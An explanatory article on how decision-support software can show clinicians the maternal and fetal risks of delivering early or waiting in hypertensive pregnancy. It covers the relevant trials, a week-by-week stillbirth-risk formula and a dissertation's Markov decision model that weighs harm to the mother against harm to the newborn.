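# Showing maternal and fetal risk to clinicians in AI decision support for delivery timing

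## The decision to deliver or wait

When a complication makes a pregnancy dangerous, clinicians have to choose between delivering the baby soon and continuing the pregnancy under close monitoring. Early delivery usually protects the mother, while waiting often protects the baby, at least before term. Decision support for delivery timing is software that gives numerical estimates of those risks for a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some tools only show a table of risks by week, while others use machine learning on hospital records. The clinician still has to weigh the mother's risks against the baby's, which are seldom of the same kind.

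Preeclampsia is the clearest case. Under the definition endorsed by FIGO, the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics, a woman has preeclampsia if her previously normal blood pressure reaches 140 systolic or 90 diastolic after 20 weeks of pregnancy and she has at least one of the following: protein in the urine, kidney or liver damage, neurological symptoms, a blood disorder such as low platelets, or a placenta that no longer supports the baby properly. Poon, Magee and colleagues (2021), in *A literature review and best practice advice for second and third trimester*, report that preeclampsia affects 2% to 5% of pregnant women and kills 76,000 women and 500,000 babies a year. The question of timing also arises with gestational hypertension, which is high blood pressure that appears after 20 weeks without any of those other signs, and with chronic hypertension, which predates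 the pregnancy or appears before 20 weeks.

### Why delivery is the treatment, and what it costs

The placenta drives preeclampsia, and the disease resolves only after the placenta is delivered. Blood-pressure drugs and magnesium sulphate (which prevents seizures) give clinicians time before delivery but do not stop the underlying process, so obstetricians call delivery the only definitive treatment. Its effect is not immediate, and Poon and colleagues warn that blood pressure tends to peak three to six days after the birth.

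In a planned delivery, clinicians start the birth by inducing labour or perform a caesarean section before labour begins. Doing this early can harm the baby. Clinicians count gestational age, the length of the pregnancy, in weeks from the last menstrual period, and term begins at 37 weeks. A baby born before then may have lungs too immature to work unaided, which is called respiratory distress syndrome. Giving the mother steroids shortly before the birth helps the baby's lungs mature. Very early birth also brings a risk of bleeding in the brain, infection and bowel damage. The most serious of these complications are rare by 34 weeks, but many babies born at 34 to 37 weeks still spend time in a neonatal unit, away from their mothers.

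The balance of risks shifts with gestational age because each further week in the womb lowers the baby's risk from prematurity, by less and less as term approaches, while the mother's disease can worsen in any week. Before 34 weeks, the baby gains so much from waiting that clinicians may delay delivery even when the mother's disease is severe. Most of the studies in *Hypertensive disorders of pregnancy in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2026 review, found better newborn outcomes with waiting until 34 weeks. From 37 weeks, the baby gains almost nothing from waiting. Chappell, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2019) explain in *Planned early delivery or expectant management for late preterm pre-eclampsia (PHOENIX)* that prompt delivery then lowers the mother's risk without adding to the baby's. Waiting can also harm the baby, since a failing placenta can stunt growth or lead to stillbirth.

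### The trials between 34 and 37 weeks

In the three weeks before term, neither delivering nor waiting is clearly better, and researchers have run randomised trials to compare them. *Immediate delivery versus expectant monitoring for hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* (Broekhuijsen, Van Baaren and colleagues, 2015) reports on HYPITAT-II, a trial of 703 women with non-severe disease at 51 Dutch hospitals. Half had a planned delivery within 24 hours, and the other half had expectant management, which means waiting under monitoring, with the goal of reaching 37 weeks.

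Serious maternal complications occurred in 4 of the 352 women in the delivery group and 11 of the 351 in the waiting group. The relative risk was 0.36, but with so few events the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 1.11, which includes no effect. Respiratory distress syndrome was more common with immediate delivery, affecting 20 babies compared with 6 in the waiting group, a relative risk of 3.3 (1.4 to 8.2). For every thousand women, immediate delivery was associated with about 20 fewer cases of serious maternal complications and about 40 more babies with respiratory distress syndrome. Broekhuijsen and colleagues concluded that routine immediate delivery was not justified. That conclusion depends partly on how bad one thinks each outcome is, and a reader who fears a mother's liver failure more than a baby's few days of breathing support could hesitate to accept it.

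Chappell and colleagues ran the larger PHOENIX trial in England and Wales, with 901 women who all had preeclampsia. The maternal outcome occurred in 65% of the planned-delivery group and 75% of the waiting group, compared with 1% and 3% in the Dutch trial. Both trials used a composite outcome, which counts women who had any one of several bad events. PHOENIX included a systolic pressure of 160 or more, which is common in preeclampsia, so its higher rates don't mean the women were proportionally sicker. Among the babies, 42% in the planned-delivery group and 34% in the waiting group died or were admitted to a neonatal unit. The excess was in admissions, and the researchers saw no sign that greater illness caused it.

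*Planned delivery or expectant management in preeclampsia* (Beardmore-Gray, Seed and colleagues, 2022) pooled individual records from six trials, covering 1,790 women with preeclampsia from 34 weeks onward. Two of the trials, PHOENIX and HYPITAT-II, supplied about three quarters of the women. Major maternal morbidity was 4.4% with waiting (39 of 884) and 2.6% with planned delivery (23 of 891), an adjusted relative risk of 0.59 (0.36 to 0.98). The newborn composite was 17.1% with waiting and 20.9% with planned delivery, an adjusted relative risk of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.47). At these rates, one woman is spared a major complication for about every 55 planned deliveries, and one more baby has a recorded problem for about every 26.

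Subtracting one of those figures from the other would be a mistake because they count different kinds of harm. The maternal list consisted of death, seizures, stroke, fluid in the lungs, kidney failure, separation of the placenta, and HELLP syndrome, a breakdown of red blood cells with liver damage and low platelets. HELLP accounted for most of the difference between the groups (12 cases against 23). On the newborn list, low blood sugar that needed a glucose drip counted the same as a brain haemorrhage. The excess came largely from breathing problems (95 babies against 66).

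The babies' breathing problems may also have depended on whether their mothers received steroids before delivery. In HYPITAT-II, only 8.6% of the women assigned to immediate delivery received steroids for the baby's lungs. In PHOENIX, 65% did, and the two groups of babies had similar rates of respiratory illness. Beardmore-Gray and colleagues think steroids explain the difference between the trials, though they did not have the data to prove it. If they are right, the baby's risk from immediate delivery depends on whether there is time to give steroids.

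"Wait" is an equally imprecise label. The median time from randomisation to birth was two days with planned delivery and six with waiting, so waiting typically added four days. In PHOENIX, 55% of the women who waited still needed delivery before 37 weeks. More babies in the waiting groups were very small for their age (10.6% were below the third centile, against 7.8% with planned delivery), probably because they had spent longer with a poorly working placenta.

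### The 2026 review, and a trial at term

The latest pooled evidence comes from a 2026 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. It covers six trials and 3,491 women with any hypertensive disorder of pregnancy. Cochrane's summary, *Early birth safer for mother and baby in high blood pressure pregnancies*, reports that planned birth after 34 weeks nearly halved serious maternal complications and did not increase caesarean sections, both with high certainty. The 2017 version of the review had already found fewer maternal complications, but it had few data on the babies and found no clear difference for them.

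The new review now reports a probable benefit for babies as well, with about 75% fewer stillbirths. This estimate has moderate certainty and rests on a single trial in India and Zambia, where stillbirth is more common; the trials in high-income countries recorded none. The review also concludes that planned birth probably does not raise admissions to neonatal units, but in the pooled preeclampsia data, 47.5% of babies in the planned-delivery group were admitted, against 39.2% in the waiting group. The review's wider mix of diagnoses and countries may explain why the two results differ.

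Catherine Cluver, the review's senior author, firmly concludes that clinicians should offer planned birth for preeclampsia from 34 weeks, and no later than 37. In *Pre-eclampsia*, a perspective article from November, Beardmore-Gray, Cluver and Shennan (2026) also argue that health systems should put resources into antenatal care and planned early birth. Beardmore-Gray led both the review and the 2022 pooling, so these conclusions come from one group of researchers and don't independently confirm each other. Still, their evidence has changed the case for waiting after 34 weeks, which now rests mostly on avoiding short-term newborn illness and much less on an expectation that waiting will keep the baby safer overall.

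For women with high blood pressure but no preeclampsia, the evidence is more limited. The WILL trial, reported in *Determining optimal timing of birth for women with chronic or gestational hypertension* (Magee, Kirkham and colleagues, 2024), assigned 403 British women to planned birth at 38 weeks or to usual care at term. Women in the planned group gave birth about six days earlier. A poor maternal outcome occurred in 13% of the planned group and 12% of the usual-care group (adjusted relative risk 1.16, 0.72 to 1.87), and 14 babies in each group needed neonatal care for four hours or more. However, the funder stopped the trial after slow recruitment, at 37% of the intended 1,080 women, and the maternal outcome was half as common as the planners had assumed. Magee and colleagues reasonably describe the result as reassuring about birth at 38 weeks, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit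 or a moderate harm to the mother.

### What guidelines fix and what they leave open

Poon and colleagues list findings that warrant delivery in any week of pregnancy: a severe headache that does not go away, repeated visual disturbance, a seizure or stroke; severe hypertension despite three classes of drug; fluid in the lungs or oxygen saturation under 90%; falling platelets or rising creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys); separation of the placenta with the mother or baby in difficulty; and worrying signs in the baby. Without any of these findings, the rules depend on the week of pregnancy.

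| Situation | Usual guidance | Left to judgement | As reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia before 34 weeks, no immediate reason to deliver | Wait | How much worsening should end the wait | Beardmore-Gray and colleagues |
| Preeclampsia at 34 to 37 weeks, severe features | Deliver | Whether there is time for steroids | Beardmore-Gray and colleagues |
| Preeclampsia at 34 to 37 weeks, no severe features | Wait until 37 weeks | Whether to deliver sooner | Beardmore-Gray and colleagues |
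| Preeclampsia from 37 weeks | Deliver | Induction or caesarean | Beardmore-Gray and colleagues |
| Gestational hypertension | May offer birth from 37 weeks | The date | Magee and colleagues |
| Chronic hypertension | May offer birth from 38 weeks | The date | Magee and colleagues |

Cluver's advice would change only the third row, which rests on evidence that the American guideline itself describes as limited and inconsistent. The last two rows are weak international recommendations. British guidance names no week for these women and leaves the woman and a senior obstetrician to agree on one, while Cochrane's summary suggests delivery from 39 weeks if there are no severe features.

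Much of the remaining uncertainty is about prediction. Beardmore-Gray and colleagues note that clinicians still find it hard to tell which women will need delivery within the next seven days, whether they use risk factors or blood markers. Software might help them predict this.

### The parts of a decision-support tool

A tool of this kind has inputs, a model, a display and sometimes advice, but people decide what to do. *Recent advances in the diagnosis and management of pre-eclampsia* (Hurrell, Duhig and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple example, the online calculator fullPIERS. It uses gestational age, chest pain or breathlessness, oxygen saturation, and blood tests for creatinine, platelets and a liver enzyme to estimate the chance of a serious maternal complication in the next 48 hours. It does not predict outcomes for the baby, so it shows the clinician only the maternal side of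 the decision.

Models are usually tested first for calibration, which means that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have the event. A well-calibrated model can still mislead someone who is choosing between delivery and waiting. Suppose the doctors at a hospital promptly deliver every woman whose platelets start to fall. Few of these women go on to have complications, so a model built on the hospital's records may assign a low risk to falling platelets, even though prompt delivery kept these women safe. A clinician needs the risk under each action: the chance of a bad outcome if the woman delivers today and the chance if she waits. Randomised trials provide these risks, but only as averages. The 2.6% and 4.4% in the pooled data are risks for a whole group of women under two policies, and an individual woman's risk may be far from the average.

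To recommend delivery, software must in effect weigh harm to the mother, such as HELLP syndrome, against harm to the baby, such as a stay in a neonatal unit. Somebody has to choose how much weight each outcome gets, whether or not the screen shows it.

### Four things called simulation

Much of the research on these tools consists of simulation studies, in which researchers generate or stage the patients, outcomes or clinical situation instead of observing them in care. There are four rather different kinds of simulation study.

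In a calculated cohort, the researcher imagines a group of, say, 10,000 women at 38 weeks, multiplies that number by published rates of stillbirth or newborn illness for each possible week of delivery, and compares the totals. One study made this week-by-week comparison for chronic hypertension. The calculation treats the women as identical, so a rise in one woman's blood pressure last week cannot change her risk this week. Such calculations sometimes precede a trial. *Preeclampsia Prevention by Timed Birth at Term* (Magee and colleagues, 2023) analysed screening combined with timed birth before a trial tested risk-based timing in 8,094 women. Preeclampsia occurred in 3.9% of births with risk-based timing and 5.6% under usual care, according to HealthDay's *Planned early term birth cuts preeclampsia incidence in high risk women* (2025).

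In a microsimulation, the computer creates patients one at a time, gives each her own characteristics, and moves her through the pregnancy week by week, using random draws to decide whether each event happens. Her history can change her later odds. After many thousands of runs, the researcher sees a spread of outcomes instead of a single total. The odds still come from earlier studies or from assumptions, so if the builders enter a benefit from early induction, the results will show one.

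Other researchers start with a treatment rule that an algorithm has learned from data and ask how patients would have fared under it. When they use recorded patients, they must estimate the outcome wherever the rule and the clinician disagree, because the record contains only what followed the clinician's choice. Simulated patients avoid this problem because the program can generate an outcome for either choice. However, those outcomes depend on the program's assumptions about the disease, and a rule can perform well because of errors in those assumptions.

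In simulation studies, clinicians make decisions about invented patients or replayed real cases. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a risk display, then measure whether it changes what clinicians decide, how long they take, or how willing they are to follow wrong advice. The decisions are real, but no patient can be harmed, and a doctor considering one case in a quiet room works differently than she would on a labour ward at night. Better decisions in a simulation make it plausible that using the tool would improve the health of mothers or babies, but researchers have to follow real pregnancies to measure that benefit.

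## Chronic hypertension at term: a week-by-week comparison

A woman with chronic hypertension who reaches 37 weeks without preeclampsia has no urgent reason to deliver, but her baby is more likely than most to be stillborn while she waits. *Optimizing Delivery Timing in Pregnant Patients With Chronic Hypertension at Term* (Hamilton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares delivery with waiting week by week, using arithmetic that fits on a printed chart.

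The study used American birth and death certificates for 2014 to 2018. It included 227,977 single births at 37 to 42 weeks to women with chronic hypertension, excluding women with diabetes or recorded preeclampsia and babies with known malformations. These records contained 439 stillbirths and 493 deaths in the first year of life. Serious newborn illness was defined as at least one of admission to a neonatal intensive care unit, six hours or more of assisted ventilation, seizures, or an Apgar score (a rating of the baby's condition, out of 10) of 3 or less five minutes after birth.

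### The formula, worked for one week

Let n(t) be the chance that a baby born in week t has one of these illnesses or dies within a year. Let s(t) be the chance that a baby still in the womb at the start of week t is stillborn during that week. The two choices then carry these risks:

- Deliver in week t: n(t)
- Wait one week: s(t) + (1 − s(t)) × n(t+1)

If the mother waits a week, the baby is stillborn during that week with probability s(t). Otherwise, the baby is born the next week and faces that week's newborn risk. Rosenstein, Cheng and colleagues (2012) developed this comparison for deaths alone in *Risk of stillbirth and infant death stratified by gestational age*, using 3.8 million Californian births. Hamilton and colleagues added newborn illness.

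At 39 weeks, the stillbirth risk for the coming week was 7.5 per 10,000, and the newborn risk at 40 weeks was 743 per 10,000. Waiting a week therefore carried a risk of 0.00075 + 0.99925 × 0.0743 = 0.0750, or 750 per 10,000, compared with 651 per 10,000 for delivering at 39 weeks. The researchers added the two waiting risks without the 1 − s(t) factor, which changes the result by less than 1 in 10,000. The following table repeats the calculation for each week, with all figures per 10,000.

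| Week | Stillbirth during the week | Death or illness: deliver | Death or illness: wait | Death only: deliver | Death only: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 6.6 | 1,287 | 821 | 27.5 | 28.9 |
| 38 | 6.5 | 815 | 658 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| 39 | 7.5 | 651 | 750 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 743 | 860 | 18.0 | 31.5 |
| 41 | 12.3 | 849 | 872 | 21.3 | 39.0 |

On the combined count, waiting is better at 37 and 38 weeks and delivering is better at 39 and 40, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that 39 weeks gives the best balance. They found the same week was best for Black women, whose babies had higher risks throughout, and for babies who were small for their gestational age.

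Waiting at 39 weeks carried a relative risk of death or serious illness of 1.15 (1.10 to 1.21). The absolute difference is about one percentage point, which is smaller than "15% more risk" makes it sound. The number needed to deliver is 1 divided by that difference, so 101 women (74 to 156) would have to deliver at 39 weeks instead of 40 to prevent one such event. Stillbirths account for only 7.5 of the 99 extra events per 10,000 with waiting. Nearly all the rest are newborn illnesses, so the event prevented would usually be an illness, probably an admission to intensive care.

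The researchers also estimate that delivery at 39 weeks would prevent 450 such events a year in the United States. They applied the 1-in-101 benefit to all 45,000 women with chronic hypertension who deliver at term each year, but that benefit is only for women who would otherwise go past 39 weeks. In their data, only about 9,000 women a year reached 40 weeks, so the same calculation for them gives about 90 events prevented.

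### Counting stillbirths per ongoing pregnancy

The stillbirth risk has to be calculated as a share of all the women still pregnant at the start of the week, because any of their babies could die during it. The rates in the table imply about 150 stillbirths in week 37, which is 6.6 per 10,000 ongoing pregnancies but 31 per 10,000 births, since only 48,130 of the women gave birth that week. In week 39, the figures are 7.5 and 12. The risk to a baby in the womb rises slightly between the two weeks, while the rate per birth falls by more than half, mainly because far more women give birth in week 39.

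A clinician who saw only the falling rate might conclude that the danger of stillbirth was passing. But putting the per-birth rate into the formula would overstate the risk of death with waiting at 37 weeks as 54 per 10,000 instead of 29, which would make immediate delivery look much safer than it is.

Dividing stillbirths by births distorts the risk most early in pregnancy. *Stillbirth risk by fetal size among 126.5 million births in 15 countries* (Okwaraji, Suárez‐Idueta and colleagues, 2024) reports 42,260 stillbirths among 142,813 births at 24 weeks, or nearly 30%. But only about 1 in 3,000 of the babies still in the womb at 24 weeks was stillborn that week. Newborn illness is different because only babies who have been born can need newborn intensive care. *Measuring perinatal complications* (Caughey, 2007) therefore recommends dividing stillbirths by ongoing pregnancies and newborn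 outcomes by births, as the formula does.

Even the count of ongoing pregnancies is a little too generous. A woman who gives birth on the second day of week 39 is not at risk of stillbirth for the other five. Caughey describes a correction that subtracts half the week's births from the denominator:

s(t) = stillbirths in week t ÷ (pregnancies at the start of week t − ½ × births in week t)

In week 39, 72,179 of the 117,294 women gave birth, so the correction raises the stillbirth risk from 7.5 to 10.8 per 10,000. A Korean cohort study, *Optimal time of delivery to reduce the risk of infant mortality*, used the correction with the same waiting formula, but Hamilton and colleagues did not. It would raise their combined count for waiting only from 750 to 753, but it matters more if one looks only at deaths.

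### How long is the wait?

A stillbirth risk also needs a stated period. Some researchers have counted every stillbirth from the current week to the end of pregnancy, and Caughey describes the objections raised when one group used that figure to suggest inducing labour at 38 weeks. For the American women at 37 weeks, this method would give 19 per 10,000, about three times the risk for the coming week. But a woman who plans to deliver at 39 weeks will not face the stillbirth risk of weeks 40 to 42, so her figure should cover only the weeks she intends to wait. Her stillbirth risk in weeks 37 and 38 is about 13 per 10,000. Adding the 651 for a birth at 39 weeks gives about 664, compared with 1,287 for delivery at 37 weeks.

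Studies that follow women over time must also choose the point from which to count time. Latour, Ramachandra and colleagues (2026), in *Timescales in Time-to-Event Analyses in Pregnancy*, imagine a trial in which women start hormone injections or a placebo at 16 to 20 weeks to prevent delivery before 37 weeks. A woman who enrolls at 20 weeks reaches 37 weeks after 17 weeks in the study, while one who enrolls at 16 weeks takes 21. If the analysts count time from enrolment and treat the first woman as lost to follow-up when she reaches 37 weeks, their method still gives her some chance of a later preterm birth, which is impossible. In 1,000 simulated pregnancies, this mistake reduced the estimated benefit from the true 20 percentage points to 13.

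Counting by gestational age avoids that mistake, but the result describes what would have happened if every woman had enrolled at the same week. Latour and colleagues argue that neither clock is better in general and that researchers should choose the one that fits their question. Gestational age is the natural clock for a choice between delivery and waiting, provided the comparison starts with every woman who is still pregnant and eligible on the day of the decision. Platt (2025), in *Who Is at Risk for Stillbirth?*, similarly argues that in causal studies, the research question should determine who goes into the denominator.

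The American certificates gave gestational age only in completed weeks, so the study cannot distinguish the start of week 39 from its end. A woman at 39 weeks and 6 days moves to the "40 weeks" row the next day, although her baby's risk has barely changed.

### One death or sixty illnesses

The combined count gives a stillbirth and a short stay in intensive care equal weight. At 39 weeks this doesn't affect the choice, because delivery has the lower figure for both deaths and the combined outcome. At 37 and 38 weeks, delivery has fewer deaths but a higher combined count. Per 10,000 women at 38 weeks, immediate delivery would mean 2.7 fewer deaths and about 160 more babies who are ill but survive. Waiting is the better choice only if one death counts for less than about 60 illnesses, and many parents would surely put it higher. At 37 weeks, the break-even point is more than 300 illnesses per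 death, so the case for waiting is much stronger.

For Black women at 38 weeks, the break-even point is only about 16, because their babies' stillbirth risk is more than twice as high. The finding that 39 weeks is best for every group depends heavily on counting all events equally.

These death figures are uncertain, and the intervals at 38 weeks overlap (18.9 to 26.2 for delivering, 21.2 to 28.8 for waiting). Sudden infant death syndrome and accidents caused nearly half of the infant deaths, and many of those deaths may have had little to do with the week of delivery. A clinician should not present 2.7 fewer deaths as an established benefit of early delivery, but the combined count does not show this uncertainty.

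### The mother, and the reasons for delivery

The comparison leaves out harm to the mother, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge. The WILL trial of planned birth at 38 weeks gives some idea of that harm. Magee and colleagues found preeclampsia in 28% of the planned-birth group and 38% of the usual-care group, a relative risk of 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98), or one fewer case for every ten planned births. Magee, Kirkham and colleagues (2025) corrected a passage in the original article that described this as "no association" in a notice titled *Correction*. Preeclampsia was a secondary outcome with a broad definition, and the trial's main measure of maternal harm showed no difference. Still, one fewer case per ten women is a large effect to leave out of a comparison that favours waiting at 38 weeks.

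The formula also uses babies born at 39 weeks to predict what would have happened to babies born at 38 if their mothers had waited, but the two groups of mothers may have differed from the start. Doctors often deliver at 37 or 38 weeks because something has gone wrong, and the certificates do not record why a woman delivered when she did or whether anyone planned it. American hospitals also discourage elective deliveries before 39 weeks, so week 39 probably includes many healthy women with scheduled births. Both patterns would make waiting until 39 weeks look safer than it is for a woman who is well at 38.

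Excluding preeclampsia adds to the problem, because a woman who waits and then develops it drops out of the data, along with any harm to her baby. In WILL, where about half the women had chronic hypertension, 54 of the 202 women in usual care developed preeclampsia before giving birth. Hamilton and colleagues recognise that the exclusion could make their recommended week too late.

Delivery at 38 weeks would result in about 16 more ill babies per 1,000 than waiting until 39, according to the American figures. WILL found almost no difference in admissions to neonatal care, but its interval ran from about 50 fewer per 1,000 to 60 more, so the result is compatible with both the predicted increase and no effect. A trial would need more than 8,000 women, about 20 times as many as WILL enrolled, to reliably detect a difference of 16 per 1,000. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a secondary analysis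 of CHAP, a trial of blood-pressure treatment. The analysis found no overall difference between planned delivery and waiting at 37, 38 or 39 weeks, but respiratory distress syndrome was more common after planned delivery at 37 weeks, and low blood sugar was more common at both 37 and 38. These findings give some support to waiting for the baby's sake.

### A display for a woman at 38 weeks

Many women face this choice at 38 weeks or earlier. In *What matters to you?*, a study of birth planning at three British hospital trusts, 24 of 55 women with chronic hypertension had a birth planned for 37 or 38 weeks. A display for a woman at 38 weeks could show the two choices side by side, with the same 1,000 women under each and a separate row for each kind of harm. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

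| Out of 1,000 women | Deliver at 38 weeks | Wait one week |
|---|---|---|
| Baby stillborn during the week | 0 (assumed) | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.8) |
| Baby dies in the first year | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.6) | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.2) |
| Baby needs intensive care or has another listed illness | 80 (78 to 82) | 64 (62 to 65) |
| Mother develops preeclampsia (WILL) | 279 | 376 |

The last row needs an on-screen note because it comes from a different group of women, and "waiting" there means usual care. WILL also counted cases from enrolment at 36 or 37 weeks, so both figures are too high for a woman who is still well at 38. The interval for WILL applies to the difference, about 100 fewer cases per 1,000 with planned birth (10 to 190). The intervals in the other rows are narrow because the study was large. They account only for chance, and the true figures could easily fall outside them because the women who delivered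 differed from those who waited.

These figures are all averages, but a tool could replace the stillbirth figure with an estimate for the individual woman. *BART with Targeted Smoothing* (2018) describes a statistical model that estimates how stillbirth risk changes from week to week for a patient with particular risk factors. An earlier model offered only two curves, one for high-risk and one for low-risk patients. Suppose the newer model put a woman's stillbirth risk at 38 weeks at three times the average. Her combined risk with waiting would rise only from 66 to 67 per 1,000, still well below the 82 for delivery. But her baby's risk of death with waiting would rise from 2.5 to 3.8 per 1,000, compared with 2.2 if she delivered now, and she would see that only if the display listed deaths in separate rows.

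## The Arizona model: one weight for mother and newborn

The week-by-week comparison for chronic hypertension left out harm to the mother and treated all women in the same week as alike. In a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, *The Optimal Control of Child Delivery for Women with Hypertensive Disorders*, Demirtas (2018) tried to fix both problems. In Demirtas's model, the mother's disease can worsen from one week to the next, and a single number, the maternal weight α, sets how much harm to her counts relative to harm to the newborn. The model covers gestational hypertension and preeclampsia. Demirtas left out chronic hypertension because clinicians find it hard to tell when preeclampsia has developed on top of it.

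### States, choices and the recursion

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. Three facts define a woman's state:

- her health, at one of four levels: no hypertensive disorder, gestational hypertension, preeclampsia without severe features, or severe preeclampsia
- the week of pregnancy, from 33 to 42
- whether she is still pregnant, has given birth after spontaneous labour, or has had a planned delivery

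At the start of each week, the clinician either waits or intervenes by induction or caesarean section. Intervening ends the process at once. If the clinician waits, the woman may go into labour or stay pregnant, and in either case her disease may stay the same or get worse but cannot improve. At 42 weeks, the clinician must intervene.

Let M be the chance that the mother has at least one listed complication, and N the same chance for the newborn. Both depend on the mother's health, the week and how the birth began. Let V(h, t) be the lowest weighted risk that a woman with health h can expect at the start of week t. The recursion is then:

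- Intervene: A(h, t) = α × M(h, t) + (1 − α) × N(h, t)
- Wait: B(h, t) = the sum, over every health level h′ that is the same as h or worse, of p(h′) × V(h′, t+1) + q(h′) × L(h′, t)
- V(h, t) = the smaller of A(h, t) and B(h, t)

Here p(h′) is the chance that she is still pregnant a week later with health h′, and q(h′) is the chance that she goes into labour during the week with health h′. L is the weighted risk of a birth after spontaneous labour, calculated the same way as A. The weight α ranges from 0, where only the newborn counts, to 1, where only the mother does. At 0.5, one maternal event counts as much as one newborn event.

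One can solve this backwards from 42 weeks, where V is the risk of delivering. That value is used to calculate the risk of waiting at 41 weeks, and the same step is repeated back to week 33. This makes waiting more flexible than in the chronic hypertension table, where "wait one week" meant giving birth the following week whatever happened. In the Arizona model, a clinician who waits can reassess after a week, then deliver if the woman has developed preeclampsia or keep waiting if she has not.

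### Estimates from one hospital system

The weekly probabilities come from the records of 8,300 women who gave birth between 2012 and 2015 at Maricopa Integrated Health System, a public hospital system in Arizona. Most were Hispanic and had Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. About 15% developed gestational hypertension or preeclampsia, but very few stayed pregnant for long with preeclampsia. No week had more than 13 women with severe disease or 21 with the milder form.

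Demirtas removed erratic jumps in the estimates by imposing rules, for example that the chance of getting worse never falls as pregnancy advances. An obstetrician with more than 25 years of experience had confirmed these patterns. The rules also make the figures for the sickest women depend heavily on clinical opinion. Demirtas then simulated the 8,300 pregnancies 1,000 times and found that the number of women in each state generally matched the records. The probabilities came from the same records, so this did not test the model on new patients.

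Smoothing cannot correct for how doctors choose which patients wait. They usually let a woman with severe preeclampsia stay pregnant only if she seems stable, so the model may make waiting look safer than it is for other women with the same diagnosis.

Demirtas cites 8,225 single live births at 33 to 42 weeks for the harms, although the detailed tables cover 7,550. The maternal composite counted women with any of a long list of complications, from liver failure to severe tears and heavy bleeding after the birth, and those who needed a transfusion or intensive care. The newborn composite counted deaths, intensive care admissions and diagnoses such as birth injuries and breathing problems. Neither composite gave extra weight to worse events. The lists were so broad that harm was common even without a hypertensive disorder. After spontaneous labour at 39 or 40 weeks, the estimated rates in this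 group were 19% for mothers and 6% for newborns.

Severe preeclampsia multiplied the odds of maternal harm by 2.5 (1.95 to 3.18) but had no clear effect on the newborn once Demirtas adjusted for the week and type of delivery. Birth at 35 or 36 weeks instead of 39 or 40 multiplied the odds of newborn harm by 3.6 (2.8 to 4.6). Compared with spontaneous labour, induced labour was associated with lower odds of maternal harm (odds ratio 0.62) and much higher odds of newborn harm (2.39). The reasons for induction may explain some of the extra newborn harm, as with the early births in the chronic hypertension data, but the model uses these rates as the risk under each action.

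Demirtas also excluded stillbirths, so waiting in the model carries no risk that the baby will die in the womb. This is a serious omission for a disease that damages the placenta.

Demirtas handed out a questionnaire at a teaching meeting in the same hospital system in 2014 to see whether clinicians' views agreed with the records. Of 48 replies, 23 were complete and came from doctors with at least three years in obstetrics. They rated deliveries from "very safe" to "very unsafe" for each combination of maternal health, stage of pregnancy and type of delivery. Demirtas converted their answers into safety scores between 0 and 1.

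Severe preeclampsia lowered the average score by 40.5% for the mother and 17.2% for the newborn, compared with no hypertensive disorder. Delivery at 24 to 28 weeks instead of at term lowered it by 28.4% for the mother and 69.7% for the newborn. The scores measure perceived safety, so a 40.5% lower score does not mean 40.5% more complications. Still, in both the doctors' scores and the records, the mother's risk depends mostly on her disease and the newborn's mostly on the week of delivery. Demirtas did not combine the two sets of scores, so the survey did not produce an α.

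### How α moves the delivery date

The model needs harm rates for 80 kinds of delivery (four levels of health, ten weeks of gestation, and spontaneous or planned birth), but 29 of these had fewer than ten births in the data and four had none. In the first results, modest changes to the harm rates changed the best policy. With equal weights, the best policy in one version delayed delivery for severe preeclampsia beyond 40 weeks, which Demirtas rejected as implausible.

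Demirtas therefore compared 20 simpler policies. Each set a delivery week for each of the three disorders, using only weeks 34, 36, 38 and 40, and never set a later week for a sicker woman. For the sensitivity analysis, Demirtas drew 1,000 sets of harm rates from within their confidence intervals, again subject to rules about which rates should be higher, and then looked for the policy that stayed closest to the best available result in every state. The delivery weeks in that policy appear below, with a worst-case version on the right.

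| α | Gestational hypertension | Preeclampsia, not severe | Severe preeclampsia | Worst case: gestational hypertension | Worst case: preeclampsia, not severe | Worst case: severe preeclampsia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38–40 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 36–38 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 34–36 | 34 | 34 |

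In the main analysis, shifting all the weight from the newborn to the mother moves delivery four weeks earlier. The exact weeks are less certain than they look because the candidate policies excluded odd-numbered weeks, so the model cannot distinguish 37 weeks from 36 or 38. The differences in risk can also be small. At equal weights, waiting until 40 weeks for all three disorders came within 2 percentage points of the best candidate in every state.

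The worst-case version assumes that, within the confidence intervals, the disease progresses in whatever way makes waiting most harmful. In the recursion, B becomes the highest value that any allowed set of probabilities can give. This version usually favours earlier delivery because the pessimism applies only to waiting. It protects against a disease that moves faster than expected, but not against underestimating the harm of an early birth. It is most pessimistic where data are scarcest, because the confidence intervals are widest there.

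Guidelines recommend delivering women with severe preeclampsia from 34 weeks. The model recommends delivery that early only in the worst case, and only if the newborn is given no weight. This is more likely because the model underestimates the danger of severe disease than because the guidelines neglect newborns. Its data include few women with severe preeclampsia, probably the more stable ones, and it gives a seizure the same weight as a severe tear. Clinicians should not use it to justify waiting until 38 weeks with severe preeclampsia.

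The top row has a similar problem. Delivery there waits until 40 weeks for the newborn's sake, but the model leaves out stillbirths and assumes that newborn harm never rises before 41 weeks. In the American data on chronic hypertension, the baby's estimated risk of death was lower with delivery than with waiting in every week from 37 onward. If the model included stillbirths, it might favour an earlier date even when it ignored the mother.

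### Options that are worse on both sides

An option that is worse for both the mother and the newborn is worse at every α, so a tool can rule it out without deciding whose harm matters more. In the main analysis, delivering at 34 weeks for all three disorders did worse than delivering at 36 weeks at all five weights, even when only the mother counted. In the worst case, however, 34 weeks did better than 36 when only the mother counted. Whether a tool can safely rule out an option therefore depends on how fast one thinks the disease progresses.

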